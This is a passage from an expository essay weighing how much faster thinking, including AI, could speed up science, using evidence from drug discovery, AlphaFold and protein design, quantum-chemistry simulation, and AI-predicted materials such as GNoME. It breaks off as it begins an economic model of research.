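The scanning tunnelling microscope shows how the two kinds of delay can combine. Physicists understood electron tunnelling by about 1930, but Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer at IBM did not build the microscope until 1981. Ten years earlier, Russell Young's group at the US National Bureau of Standards had come close with a similar instrument, but vibration blurred its images and the Bureau ended the project. With better thinking, the group might have saved that decade by finding a way to suppress the vibration or by persuading the Bureau to continue. Better thinking would have saved less of the preceding 40 years,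 because electronics and positioning devices were much cruder then.

### Individual minds and accumulated tools

Part of the disagreement is about what "intelligence" means. It can mean an individual's cognitive ability, or the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, such as sending a spacecraft to the Moon. A Moon mission takes foundries, computers and thousands of suppliers as well as clever people. People who treat the two meanings as nearly the same will expect technology to advance rapidly once machines surpass individual minds, while those who think individual ability is a modest part of what achieving such goals takes will expect many other bottlenecks to remain.

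Human brains have changed little in 20,000 years, while technology has changed enormously, mostly because each generation inherited more tools and knowledge. This seems to favour the second view, but something that stays constant can still be the main limit. A foundry with one small furnace may improve everything else for a century, and a bigger furnace could still double its output. The total amount of thinking also wasn't constant, because the number of people grew more than a thousandfold over those 20,000 years.

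Another argument is that computers have far surpassed people at arithmetic and memory for decades, so growth should have accelerated if cognition were the overriding bottleneck. Instead, world economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% a year in the 2010s. This is evidence against the view that every cognitive advance speeds up growth. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do all of a researcher's thinking, because a scientist with a fast computer still has to choose the problem and interpret the results.

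### Research productivity

The most cited statistics on whether research is becoming harder come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020). The paper defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers producing it. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or roughly 35% growth a year. Between 1971 and 2014 that rate held fairly steady while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level, a decline of almost 7% a year.

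They also found declines in farming and medicine. Research effort across the US economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in growth.

Figures on research productivity don't separate thinking from laboratory work, so they can't show that the world is short of researchers or that more thinking no longer helps. Suppose an advance once took 50 days of thinking and 50 days of laboratory work, and now takes 1,800 days in all. Research productivity has fallen 18-fold, however those 1,800 days are divided. If the laboratory work still takes 50 days, making thinking almost instantaneous would speed up the advance 36-fold. If the thinking still takes 50 days and the laboratory work has grown to 1,750, the same change would save less than 3% of the time.

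The way Bloom and colleagues count researchers makes the two cases even harder to separate. They take total spending on research and divide it by the wage of a highly skilled worker. An instrument that costs $20 million therefore adds as much to the count as a hundred people paid $200,000 each. This is a sensible way to measure the total effort, but it combines the two inputs that the dispute is about. (Economists have since built formal models of research that treat the two separately.)

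### Drugs per dollar

Drug discovery has more informative data, because some of its inputs became much cheaper and output per dollar still fell. *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues, 2012) found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, a total fall of around 80-fold after inflation. The paper called this Eroom's law, from "Moore" spelled backwards. Over part of the same period, chemists became perhaps 800 times as productive at making new molecules to test, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

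Some of the causes they suggest have little to do with thinking or experiments. Regulators became more cautious after each safety scandal. New drugs also have to improve on a growing stock of good, cheap older ones, much as a new band would struggle if every Beatles record were free and nobody ever tired of them.

Four years later, Scannell and Bosley (2016) offered a further explanation in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. A drug company tests thousands of candidates in cells and animals and takes the best ones forward to patients. The success of this method depends on how well a candidate's score in the early test predicts its effect in people, which they measured by the correlation ρ between the two. In their model, raising ρ by 0.1 could do as much good as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

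A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose early scores and true effects both follow a bell curve, and the company picks the highest scorer out of n candidates. The expected true effect of its choice, in standard deviations above the average candidate, is

ρ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected highest score among n candidates. This rises very slowly with n, from 3.24 for 1,000 candidates to 3.85 for 10,000. With ρ = 0.4, testing ten times as many candidates therefore improves the choice from 1.30 to 1.54. Raising ρ to 0.5 and still testing only 1,000 candidates improves it to 1.62. Quantity does eventually win in this version, since 100,000 candidates at ρ = 0.4 give 1.75, but that takes a hundred times as many tests.

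This result complicates the case for both sides of the dispute. Cheaper and faster experiments did not solve drug discovery's problems, so a shortage of tests was not the main one. An AI that only proposed more candidates would be limited by the same slow growth in m(n). An AI that could predict effects in people more accurately would be far more valuable, but checking its predictions requires results from patients, which are slow and expensive to collect.

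Scannell and Bosley also suggest why the average ρ may have fallen over time. Animal tests for bacterial infections predicted the effects of antibiotics in people very well, so companies soon found good antibiotics and had less reason to keep looking. Researchers were left with diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the animal tests are poor. If that is right, early tests are least informative for the problems that remain, and one would expect drugs per dollar to fall even if scientists were thinking as well as ever.

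Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Eroom's Law*, found that drug research output per dollar had begun to rise again after about 2010. They attributed the rise partly to better information for choosing which drugs to pursue, including genetic evidence about which proteins matter in a disease. Scientists needed good judgement to use that evidence, but they could gather the evidence only because sequencing machines had become cheap enough to read the DNA of very large numbers of people.

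## 2018 to 2026: protein prediction and protein design

Proteins give a cleaner test than drugs because people can now check two predictions about them. Yudkowsky predicted that a capable enough mind could work out how proteins fold, and Drexler predicted that engineers could design new ones. Computers now do much of the work of predicting folds and designing proteins.

A protein is a chain built from 20 common kinds of amino acid, and biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. To find the shape the chain folds into, they usually had to grow a crystal of the protein and fire X-rays at it. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team at Google DeepMind, says in Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026) that one structure typically took about a year and cost perhaps $100,000.

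A computer could in principle calculate a protein's shape from the forces between its atoms, but the calculation was too long for most proteins and the estimates of the forces were too rough. By about 2010, according to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun to rely instead on a statistical clue from evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one tends to be accompanied by a mutation in the other. Comparing the same protein across many species therefore suggests which parts of the chain touch.

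### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network, a program whose millions of internal numbers are set by training on examples. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Ordinary search software first finds related sequences and lines them up in a table, one per row. The network also keeps a second table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Each entry comes to represent how the two are positioned relative to each other.

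Forty-eight processing blocks then pass information back and forth between the tables. Some of their operations work on three amino acids at a time, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. A final stage starts with all the amino acids unconnected at the same point, then moves and turns each one into place. The network feeds the result back in and repeats the process several times. It also estimates the accuracy of each part of its prediction.

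During training, the network predicted structures that laboratories had already measured, and software adjusted the network's parameters to reduce the error. This took about 11 days on 128 specialised processor cores. The team then used the trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on both these and the measured structures.

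The test was CASP, a contest held every two years, in which teams predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. In 2018 the first AlphaFold, a quite different program, did best on about a third of the targets. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 did best on 88 of 97 targets, according to *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post by the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.096 nm, less than the width of a carbon atom, while the next best entry's was 0.28 nm. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped judge the contest, called many of the predictions "essentially indistinguishable" from measured structures.

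### Replacing experiments or harvesting them

Predicting a protein structure takes five to ten minutes, which is 50,000 to 100,000 times as fast as a year of laboratory work. DeepMind has released more than 200 million predicted structures, while experimenters have measured 190,000 (Jumper, 2024, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction*).

Jumper's interview includes an example of how this can reduce later laboratory work. Biologists knew that a human protein called midnolin helps cells dispose of hundreds of other proteins, but they didn't know how it recognises them. They ran AlphaFold on midnolin paired with each of about 500 candidates. In about 40% of the pairs, AlphaFold predicted that midnolin would clamp onto a short piece of its partner. The biologists removed that piece from about ten of the partners. Nine then escaped disposal, and another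 escaped only partly. AlphaFold had predicted two clamping sites on that protein, and it escaped completely once the biologists removed both.

Measuring 500 pairs at a year each would have taken too long for anyone to try. AlphaFold made a new kind of study possible, but the researchers still needed the ten experiments to check the predictions.

The case for harvesting starts with the training data. The public Protein Data Bank held about 170,000 structures by the end of 2020. AlphaFold 2 learned from those released by April 2018. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) count about 132,000 different protein chains among them in *OpenFold*. At $100,000 each, the laboratory work would have cost about $13 billion, although the easier ones cost much less.

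The related sequences are also, in a sense, a record of experiments, since each comes from an organism whose version of the protein worked. Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it has fewer than about 30 of them to compare.

Some of AlphaFold 2's successes may be closer to recall than to prediction. A few proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold 2 has correctly predicted both shapes for some of them. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, Schafer and Porter (2024) tested a version trained on fewer structures and traced much of this success to the training data.

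Jumper's team developed the network by trial and error, not by deducing protein structures from physics as Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence doing. They tried many designs and scored each against structures already in the Protein Data Bank. At one stage they worked without any evolutionary data, so that they would have to build more physics into the network. The series of experiments was long, but it ran on computers and used structures that were already known.

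Still, the other teams at CASP could download the same structures and sequences, and their best entry had almost three times DeepMind's error. Better ideas must account for much of that gap, along with DeepMind's computing power. So by 2020 thinking was the main limit on predicting the structures of ordinary proteins, but only because laboratories had spent decades collecting the data.

### With a tenth of the data

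Ahdritz and colleagues used OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2 that anyone can retrain, to test how many of those decades were necessary. They trained it on random samples of the measured structures and scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by how well it reproduced the distances between nearby parts of the protein.

When trained on 10,000 protein chains, or 7.6% of the data, OpenFold passed a score of 0.81 early in training. The same kind of run with all the data peaked at 0.83. With 1,000 chains, OpenFold reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median score of 0.62 at the 2018 contest, though on different proteins. Jumper reported a similar result in a talk summarised in *John Jumper* (2025), and concluded that the research behind AlphaFold 2 "was worth 100-fold" as much data.

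A tenth of the data would therefore probably have been enough for a very useful predictor, though perhaps not for one as accurate as AlphaFold 2. The runs on small samples stopped too early to show whether they could match the fully trained network's score of about 0.91. Ahdritz and colleagues warn that training this short misses rarer structural features and some of the underlying physics.

A random tenth is also more varied than the tenth that biologists measured first. OpenFold did worse when trained on about 6,400 chains from only 10% of the known overall folds than when trained on 5,000 chains chosen at random.

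The Protein Data Bank passed 13,000 structures in about 2000. If a tenth of the structures is roughly enough, a shortage of structures was not the main limit on prediction over the next two decades. But better ideas alone would not have produced AlphaFold 2 in 2000, because most of the sequence data and the necessary computing power came later.

A good method for nanotechnology might need only thousands of examples, rather than hundreds of thousands. But experimenters have carried out only a handful of mechanosynthesis reactions, so a network would have to learn mostly from quantum-mechanical simulations, which have errors of their own.

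### From prediction to design

Protein design reverses the prediction problem. The engineer chooses a shape, or a job such as binding to a particular virus protein, and looks for a sequence that will fold into that shape or do that job. David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington led this work for two decades, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. In 2003 the laboratory made Top7, a protein with a fold nobody had seen in nature. The laboratory's early designs relied on Rosetta, a program that scores structures with approximate physics. When researchers used Rosetta to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, usually well under 1% of the designs worked.

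In 2023 the laboratory published RFdiffusion, which uses the same principle as AI image generators. Its developers took known protein structures, scattered the pieces step by step into random positions, and trained a network to undo each step. The network can then start with a target and a random cloud of pieces, and arrange the pieces into a backbone that fits against the target. Another network picks a sequence for that backbone. A structure predictor then checks whether the sequence should fold as intended, and the laboratory makes only the designs that pass. About 19% of the RFdiffusion designs tested in the original paper bound their targets, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026).

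So better software raised the share of working designs perhaps a hundredfold, with largely the same laboratory methods. This is about as direct a measurement of r as the dispute has produced, but it applies to the number of proteins researchers have to make and test, not the length of the whole project. The prediction software that checks the designs also depends on the same decades of measurements as AlphaFold.

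By 2026 general-purpose AI models could run such a project. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude chose and operated the specialist design programs itself. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, and Claude found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements.

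In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models design proteins by reasoning and writing ordinary code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that GPT-6.2 proposed the three-dimensional shapes and that 35 of the 322 designs tested (10.9%) bound. Specialist programs still chose the amino acids and selected which designs to make, so the rate doesn't measure GPT-6.2's ability alone.

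The models did better when they started from something that already worked. Of 182 antibody fragments with redesigned binding loops, 128 still bound.

OpenAI also directly tested whether general reasoning can solve protein folding. Its best internal model predicted whole structures from sequences alone and scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. ESMFold2, a specialist network trained on measured structures, scored 0.93. OpenAI's model can design a binder, but it is still far worse than the specialist at folding, the task in Yudkowsky's second premise. A superintelligence might do much better, or it might train its own specialist network, as DeepMind did.

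### What an 11% hit rate means

Suppose each design has a chance p of working, independently of the others. The chance that all n designs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so to be 95% sure of at least one success a laboratory must test

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.11, n is about 26.

| Design project | Share that bound | Designs needed for a 95% chance of one binder |
|---|---|---|
| A project in which 1 in 1,000 works | 0.1% | 3,000 |
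| RFdiffusion, 2023 | 19% | 15 |
| Claude with specialist programs, August 2026 | 27% | 10 |
| GPT-6.2 with specialist programs, November 2026 | 11% | 26 |

The last three rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the projects used different sets of targets and may have counted different strengths of binding as success. Success rates vary widely between targets. In OpenAI's test, 18 of the 35 binders were for the immune protein IL-17A, and only one was for TrkA, a receptor on nerve cells. If each target had an equal share of the designs, a laboratory would need to test about 10 designs to find one binder for a target like IL-17A, and about 190 for one like TrkA.

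A technician can test 26 designs at once on a standard 96-well plate, and with the right equipment can test even 3,000 in one round. A higher hit rate therefore saves mainly money and labour for simple binders. It saves more time when each design must build on a part that already works.

A machine also needs several parts. If five of them are new and each design for a part has an 11% chance of working, a laboratory that can test the parts separately needs 40 designs per part, or 200 in all, for a 95% chance of a complete set. A laboratory that can test only finished machines needs about 186,000 of them for the same chance, because all five parts would work in only about 1.6 of every 100,000 machines. Designers can avoid most of this extra testing by choosing parts that they can check one at a time, but someone must still find out whether parts that work alone also work together.

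### Is the protein route open?

Drexler answers in his AI Prospects essay that the long-standing obstacle "has melted away". He says a long chain of developments remains, from systems of proteins through several more generations of materials and devices. But he expects thinking to set the speed: "Design will again be the bottleneck, and AI will again set the pace."

The hit rates support him on binding, but a machine also has to move in a controlled way. In 2022 Baker's laboratory reported protein rings that assemble around protein axles. Microscope images showed the rings at several angles, consistent with a rotor that can turn, but only heat moved them, and in no particular direction. In 2023 the laboratory reported hinges that switch between two shapes when another molecule binds. In 2025 it reported enzymes, designed from scratch, that repeatedly break a chosen kind of chemical bond.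 These enzymes come closest to what Drexler wanted in 1981, because they hold reactive groups in place with near-atomic precision.

*RFD4-Proteina*, a newer design model from Baker's Institute for Protein Design and the chip company NVIDIA, extends the range of parts beyond ordinary proteins to modified amino acids, sugars, DNA and RNA. Its developers also trained it on calculated energies, so it doesn't depend only on measured structures.

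An enzyme works on whatever drifts into its pocket. Mechanosynthesis needs an arm that can carry a tool to one chosen site after another. Proteins are poor material for such an arm because they are soft. A round rod fixed at one end has a sideways stiffness of

k_s = 3πEr⁴ / (4L³)

where r is its radius, L its length and E the stiffness of the material, about 2 gigapascals for a compact protein and 1,000 for diamond. A protein arm 10 nm long and 4 nm thick would have a stiffness of only about 0.075 newtons per metre. By the earlier formula for thermal motion, its tip would typically stray by 0.23 nm at room temperature, which is more than the length of a carbon–carbon bond.

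Doubling the thickness makes the arm 16 times as stiff and cuts the typical error to about 0.06 nm. That is within the limit of about 0.1 nm in Drexler's essay, but twice the tolerance that Freitas and Merkle's team calculated for the hardest placement on diamond. So a thick or well-braced protein arm might handle reactions that tolerate larger errors, and choosing those reactions depends on thinking. The arm would also need a motor that turns in a chosen direction and a way for an operator to control each step. Some natural proteins already work as motors, and better design could plausibly produce both the motor and the controls sooner.

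Designers of moving parts have less data than designers of binders. The Protein Data Bank consists mostly of static structures, and AlphaFold 2 learned to predict the structure most likely to appear in it. Testing a motor also takes longer than testing whether a protein binds its target. But a laboratory can order a gene and have the protein within weeks, so Drexler is probably right that most of the delay for these early machines will come from designs that don't work.

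His claim is much weaker for the step from proteins to stiff, diamond-like materials, where the chemistry is still missing. AlphaFold 2 was trained on 132,000 measured protein structures, but there are no such examples for this step.

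## 2020 to 2026: simulation in place of chemical experiments

Anyone designing the step from proteins to diamond-like materials has no measured examples to learn from, so they have to calculate what the reactions would do. This is possible in principle, because electrons determine which bonds form, and physicists have known the equation that governs electrons since 1926. If a computer could solve it quickly and accurately for any group of atoms, a chemist could try a million reactions without entering a laboratory, and r would be very large.

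### Why knowing the law is not enough

The electrons in a molecule all repel each other, so the Schrödinger equation has to treat them together. Its solution assigns a number to every possible combination of their positions. On a coarse grid with ten points along each of the three dimensions, one electron requires 1,000 numbers, two require a million, and N require 10^(3N). Water has 10 electrons and requires 10^30 numbers. Benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms with six hydrogen atoms attached, has 42 electrons and requires 10^126, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

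Chemists therefore use approximations. For coupled cluster, the one they trust most for ordinary molecules, the computing required grows as the seventh power of the molecule's size, so a molecule ten times as large takes ten million times as much. DFT, the faster method behind the early diamond calculations, works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on only three coordinates however many electrons there are. The computing it requires grows roughly as the cube of the molecule's size, so the larger molecule takes about a thousand times as much. Luise, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* that DFT would be exact if chemists knew one term in it, which covers the subtler ways electrons affect each other. Instead, they choose among hundreds of approximations to that term, often by checking them against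 experiments.

Better methods can reduce the amount of computation needed. In 2013 chemists modeled a whole small protein of 644 atoms using a version of coupled cluster that ignores most interactions between distant electrons. 虎嗅网's *超算最高奖得主：光靠AI，算不出好材料* (2026), a profile of the physicist Wang Linwang, describes an algorithm that won his team a major supercomputing prize in 2008. The algorithm cut a calculation on 13,824 atoms from an expected four to six weeks to two or three hours, roughly a 300-fold speedup. Wang still thinks that no materials calculation is big enough, since a material's strength often depends on defects that extend over far more atoms.

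### What an error of 0.1 electronvolts does

Most reactions have to cross an energy barrier, and the rate depends exponentially on its height E:

rate ∝ exp(−E / k_B·T)

At room temperature k_B·T is about 0.026 eV, so if a calculation puts the barrier 0.1 eV too high, the predicted rate is too low by a factor of exp(0.1/0.026), or about 50. Luise and colleagues compared several approximations on a standard set of 76 barriers. The last column of the table below converts each approximation's average error into an error in the rate.

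| Approximation used in DFT | Average error in the barrier | Error in the rate at room temperature |
|---|---|---|
| revPBE, a cheap one | 0.34 eV | 500,000-fold |
| B3LYP, for decades the most popular | 0.22 eV | 5,000-fold |
| Skala, learned by a neural network | 0.08 eV | 19-fold |
| ωB97M-V, a more expensive one | 0.06 eV | 9-fold |

Often a chemist only needs to know which of two reactions will happen more often. That depends on the difference between their energy barriers, and errors in the calculated barriers partly cancel if the reactions are similar. But even a 0.1 eV error in the difference can lead a chemist to expect one reaction about 98% of the time at room temperature when the two are equally likely.

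A designer can allow for this by choosing reactions with a wide margin. If only the barriers matter, Merkle's target of one error in a billion requires the unwanted reaction's barrier to be at least 0.54 eV higher than the wanted reaction's at room temperature. A designer whose method is typically wrong by 0.1 eV could accept only reactions with a predicted gap of at least 0.64 eV, and would need a larger gap to guard against the occasional bad prediction. At 80 kelvin the required gap falls to 0.14 eV, so a predicted gap of 0.24 eV would be enough to cover the typical error. This is exploratory engineering applied to chemistry, and it leaves fewer reactions to choose from.

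### Learning the missing term

Luise and colleagues trained Microsoft's Skala, the neural network in the table, to supply the unknown term in DFT. They used about 400,000 energy differences, most of which they had computed with methods close to coupled cluster. On a wide range of tests, Skala's overall error was 2.8 kilocalories per mole, against 3.2 for ωB97M-V, whose computing time grows faster with the size of the molecule. Chemists usually want errors no larger than 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 0.043 eV. More varied training data made Skala steadily more accurate.

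Nearly all the training data came from calculations, so thinking and computing power did work that might otherwise have needed a laboratory. Chemists had checked the underlying methods against experiments, but they did not have to measure 400,000 molecules. This partly answers the worry that a network for mechanosynthesis would have nothing reliable to learn from, because carbon, hydrogen, silicon and germanium all belong to the part of the periodic table where these methods work best.

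But some of Skala's remaining errors matter for nanotechnology. Its errors were more than three times as large as B3LYP's when ranking different ways of arranging 60 carbon atoms in a cage. It also had no training data on total energies for molecules in which several arrangements of the electrons compete. A molecule with a half-broken bond can be in that state, which matters because mechanosynthesis consists of making and breaking bonds.

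AI agents have also begun to do the routine work of quantum chemistry. In October 2026 the Acceleration Consortium, a research network based in Toronto, announced El Agente Quntur, which helps researchers with quantum chemistry calculations. The University of Bonn's *Electrons Reveal What Will Happen in the Test Tube* (2026) describes a chemist's trial of AI for the programming this work requires. Agents like these save researchers' time, but the calculations they set up have the same accuracy and running time as those set up by a person.

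### Machine-learned force models

A much faster approach leaves the electrons out. A machine-learned force model is a neural network that takes the positions and elements of a group of atoms and predicts their energy. The force on each atom follows from how the energy changes when the atom moves:

F = −dE/dx

To train the network, developers run DFT on many arrangements of atoms and adjust the network until its energies and forces match DFT's. A simulation then moves every atom forward by a short time step, usually about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), recalculates the forces and repeats. Each atom's energy depends mostly on its neighbours, so the computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials* (2026) reports that these models can replace DFT outright for a growing set of tasks, with several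 orders of magnitude less computation.

The training sets have become very large. OMol25, which Meta and its partners released in 2025, contains more than 100 million DFT calculations on systems of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took about 6 billion processor hours, some 60,000 times as many as the 2006 study of placing carbon on diamond used.

The results are good but uneven. *ILMlip* (2026) presents a family of fast models, one of which predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts with an average error of 58 degrees. But the predicted densities of molten alkali chlorides, the group that includes table salt, were 11 to 18% too low.

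*How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) points out that developers train force models to reproduce DFT, so a model that matched it perfectly would repeat DFT's mistakes. A model can also go wrong on arrangements of atoms unlike those it was trained on. Most training sets consist mainly of atoms near their resting positions, but a reaction passes over an energy barrier, where old bonds are stretched and new ones only partly formed. *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials* (2026) says that nobody fully understands how well ready-made models reproduce such arrangements. Developers can improve a model by running DFT on the relevant arrangements and retraining it, which requires computing power but no laboratory work.

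Models that leave out electrons have trouble with reactions that depend on an extra one. *Machine Learning Model for the Chemistry of a Solvated Electron* (Gao, Xie and Car, 2026) captures how an extra electron reacts in water by keeping that single electron in the model and treating it with quantum mechanics.

### 381,000 predicted crystals

The best-known attempt to discover materials this way is GNoME, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. A neural network screened candidate crystals, DFT checked the promising ones, and the results were used to retrain the network. GNoME produced 2.2 million candidates, of which about 381,000 made the final list of stable structures. "Stable" here means that no combination of other known compounds with the same overall composition has a lower calculated energy.

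In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random and found a close relative of every one among the crystals chemists already knew. About 42,000 entries, or 11%, contained highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which have little practical use. Silicon Republic reported that DeepMind told The Register it stood by all the claims in its paper.

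Their most important objection was that DFT treats a crystal as perfectly ordered and at absolute zero. One GNoME entry gives terbium and samarium separate places in the crystal, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size. In a real furnace the two would almost certainly mix at random, and the product would be a variation on a known compound.

In *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis*, Song, Law and Cheng (2026) used DFT to calculate the energy needed to rearrange the similar atoms in 23 suspicious GNoME entries. The median was 0.0001 eV per atom, compared with 0.036 eV for ten crystals known from experiments. At room temperature, heat favours an even mixture of two elements by k_B·T·ln 2, or about 0.018 eV for each site they share. That is much more than the energy keeping most of these GNoME structures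 ordered. In a sample of 5,000 GNoME structures, about 41% had more distinct kinds of atomic site than real crystals usually do, which is a common sign of this artificial ordering.

Disorder is too common to treat as an exception. Jakob, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Crystallographic Disorder*, found it in 47% of the roughly 220,000 entries in the main database of known inorganic crystals. They also built a tool to predict disorder, and more than 80% of the predicted materials in one dataset showed signs of it, according to the Fritz Haber Institute's *New International Study Uncovers Major Limitations in AI-Driven Materials Discovery*. *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) reports an argument that the compound Microsoft made to test its crystal generator, MatterGen, belongs to a known family of disordered compounds.

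### The A-Lab dispute

The A-Lab at Berkeley tried to make some of the predicted compounds. Its robots mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product, while software chooses the recipes. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the results and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions of known compounds. The paper also found that the automated X-ray analysis was unreliable, often identifying the target compound when a mixture of known compounds explained the pattern better.

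Szymanski and colleagues at A-Lab conceded part of this in a 2026 *Author Correction*, writing that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. After checking the X-ray patterns by hand, they upheld 36 successes, now out of 57 targets, and called four others inconclusive. They count a partly disordered version of a target as a success, so the lab could have made most of its targets without discovering anything. An independent check, *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026), supports the critics on novelty. It finds that 22 of 35 compounds reported as made have a disordered parent that chemists had already described.

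Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target, and a compound's calculated stability had no clear relation to whether the lab could make it. Of the 17 targets the lab missed, 11 involved reactions that were too slow, and the team later made two of those by regrinding the powder and heating it to a higher temperature. Errors in the DFT calculations explained only three of the misses, so calculating the energy of the finished crystal more accurately would have prevented few of them. The software did save experiments by recording which pairs of powders react and what they form. It used those records to predict the results of many untried recipes, which cut the number worth testing by up to 80%, so r is at most 5 for that part of the work.

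Chemists have since made few of the predicted crystals. According to *From prediction to realization*, several hundred of the millions had been made by the time the predictions were published, and *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) found another 17 GNoME structures that chemists had recently synthesised. These counts are weak evidence of how many predictions are wrong, because nobody has tried to make most of the crystals. A 2026 company benchmark, Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, suggests that general-purpose AI has the same gap between predicting materials and making them. It tested whether seven models could find new insulating materials for computer chips. The models averaged between 1.3 and 4 materials per run that passed the computer checks, but only one material from all the models had a plausible recipe. Stronger models have appeared since.

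### Three sources of surprise

An experiment can contradict a calculation because the equations took too much computation to solve accurately, because the real conditions differed from those assumed, or because the outcome depended on a tiny difference. Better thinking helps most with the first problem. Wang's algorithm and Skala each reduced the computation needed or improved accuracy without a new instrument, and a superintelligence would probably find further improvements. However, computer scientists have proved that finding the lowest energy of some systems of interacting electrons is hard even for a quantum computer. Such proofs concern the worst cases. Similar proofs exist for simplified models of protein folding, yet AlphaFold predicts the structures of most natural proteins well.

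Unknown conditions are much harder to work out by reasoning. Even in a vacuum at about a ten-trillionth of atmospheric pressure, stray gas can cover a surface with one layer of molecules in three hours, if they all stick. A physicist can calculate that rate in a minute, but has to look at the surface to find out where the molecules have landed. The last few atoms on a microscope's tip are also unknown until someone tests them. Intelligence can help indirectly, by choosing a surface that stays clean, designing a process that tolerates a few stray molecules, or getting more out of each measurement. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, similarly argue that AI needs deep chemical insight to turn predictions into real materials, because data are scarce and synthesis is complicated.

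More accurate calculation helps little when the outcome depends on a tiny difference. To predict which arrangement of terbium and samarium has the lowest energy, a method might have to be accurate to 0.0001 eV per atom, which is hundreds of times smaller than the barrier errors in the table. Even then, the answer would hardly matter, because heat mixes the atoms. A designer can avoid most such cases by choosing elements that differ clearly and reactions with wide margins. Intelligence therefore helps very little here unless the designer is free to choose the target, in which case it helps a great deal.

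### Why machine parts are easier than reactions

A bearing or gear made of diamond-like material is much easier to simulate than the reactions that would build it. In a working part, every atom stays near its resting position and no bonds break. For small movements the part behaves like a spring, so the designer mainly needs its stiffness. By the earlier formula, a 20% error in the stiffness changes the typical thermal motion by only about 10%. A 20% error in a reaction barrier of 0.5 eV, or 0.1 eV, changes the reaction rate about 50-fold.

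The fast force models are also well suited to stiff parts, because their training data mostly describe atoms near rest. Song and colleagues provide a rough check, having used DFT to calculate the resistance to compression of 260 crystals that MatterGen had proposed as nearly as hard to compress as diamond. The median DFT result was 94% of what a force model had predicted. An engineer can compensate for an error of that size by making the part slightly thicker.

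This is why the machine designs in *Nanosystems* could be largely sound while the way to build them stayed uncertain. The calculations are less reliable where parts touch, because strained surfaces can rearrange or bond to each other, so a designer has to check those places with the slower methods.

The 65 reaction sequences that Freitas and Merkle published in 2008 are of the sensitive kind. A chemist in 2026 could recalculate them with far better methods and discard those with narrow margins before anyone tries the rest in a laboratory.

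## 2017 to 2026: economic models of research with abundant thinking

In protein design and quantum chemistry, better software replaced some experiments and left others as necessary as before. Economists can describe such a mixture with a formula they developed for labour and machinery in factories. Let C be the amount of thinking that goes into research and E the amount of experimental work, both measured so that today's level is 1. The pace of research is then

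output = [aC^p + (1 − a)E^p]^(1/p)

The weight a is the share of research that thinking accounts for today. The number p sets how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p). At an elasticity of 0.5, if experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thinking, laboratories use about 0.5% more thinking per experiment.

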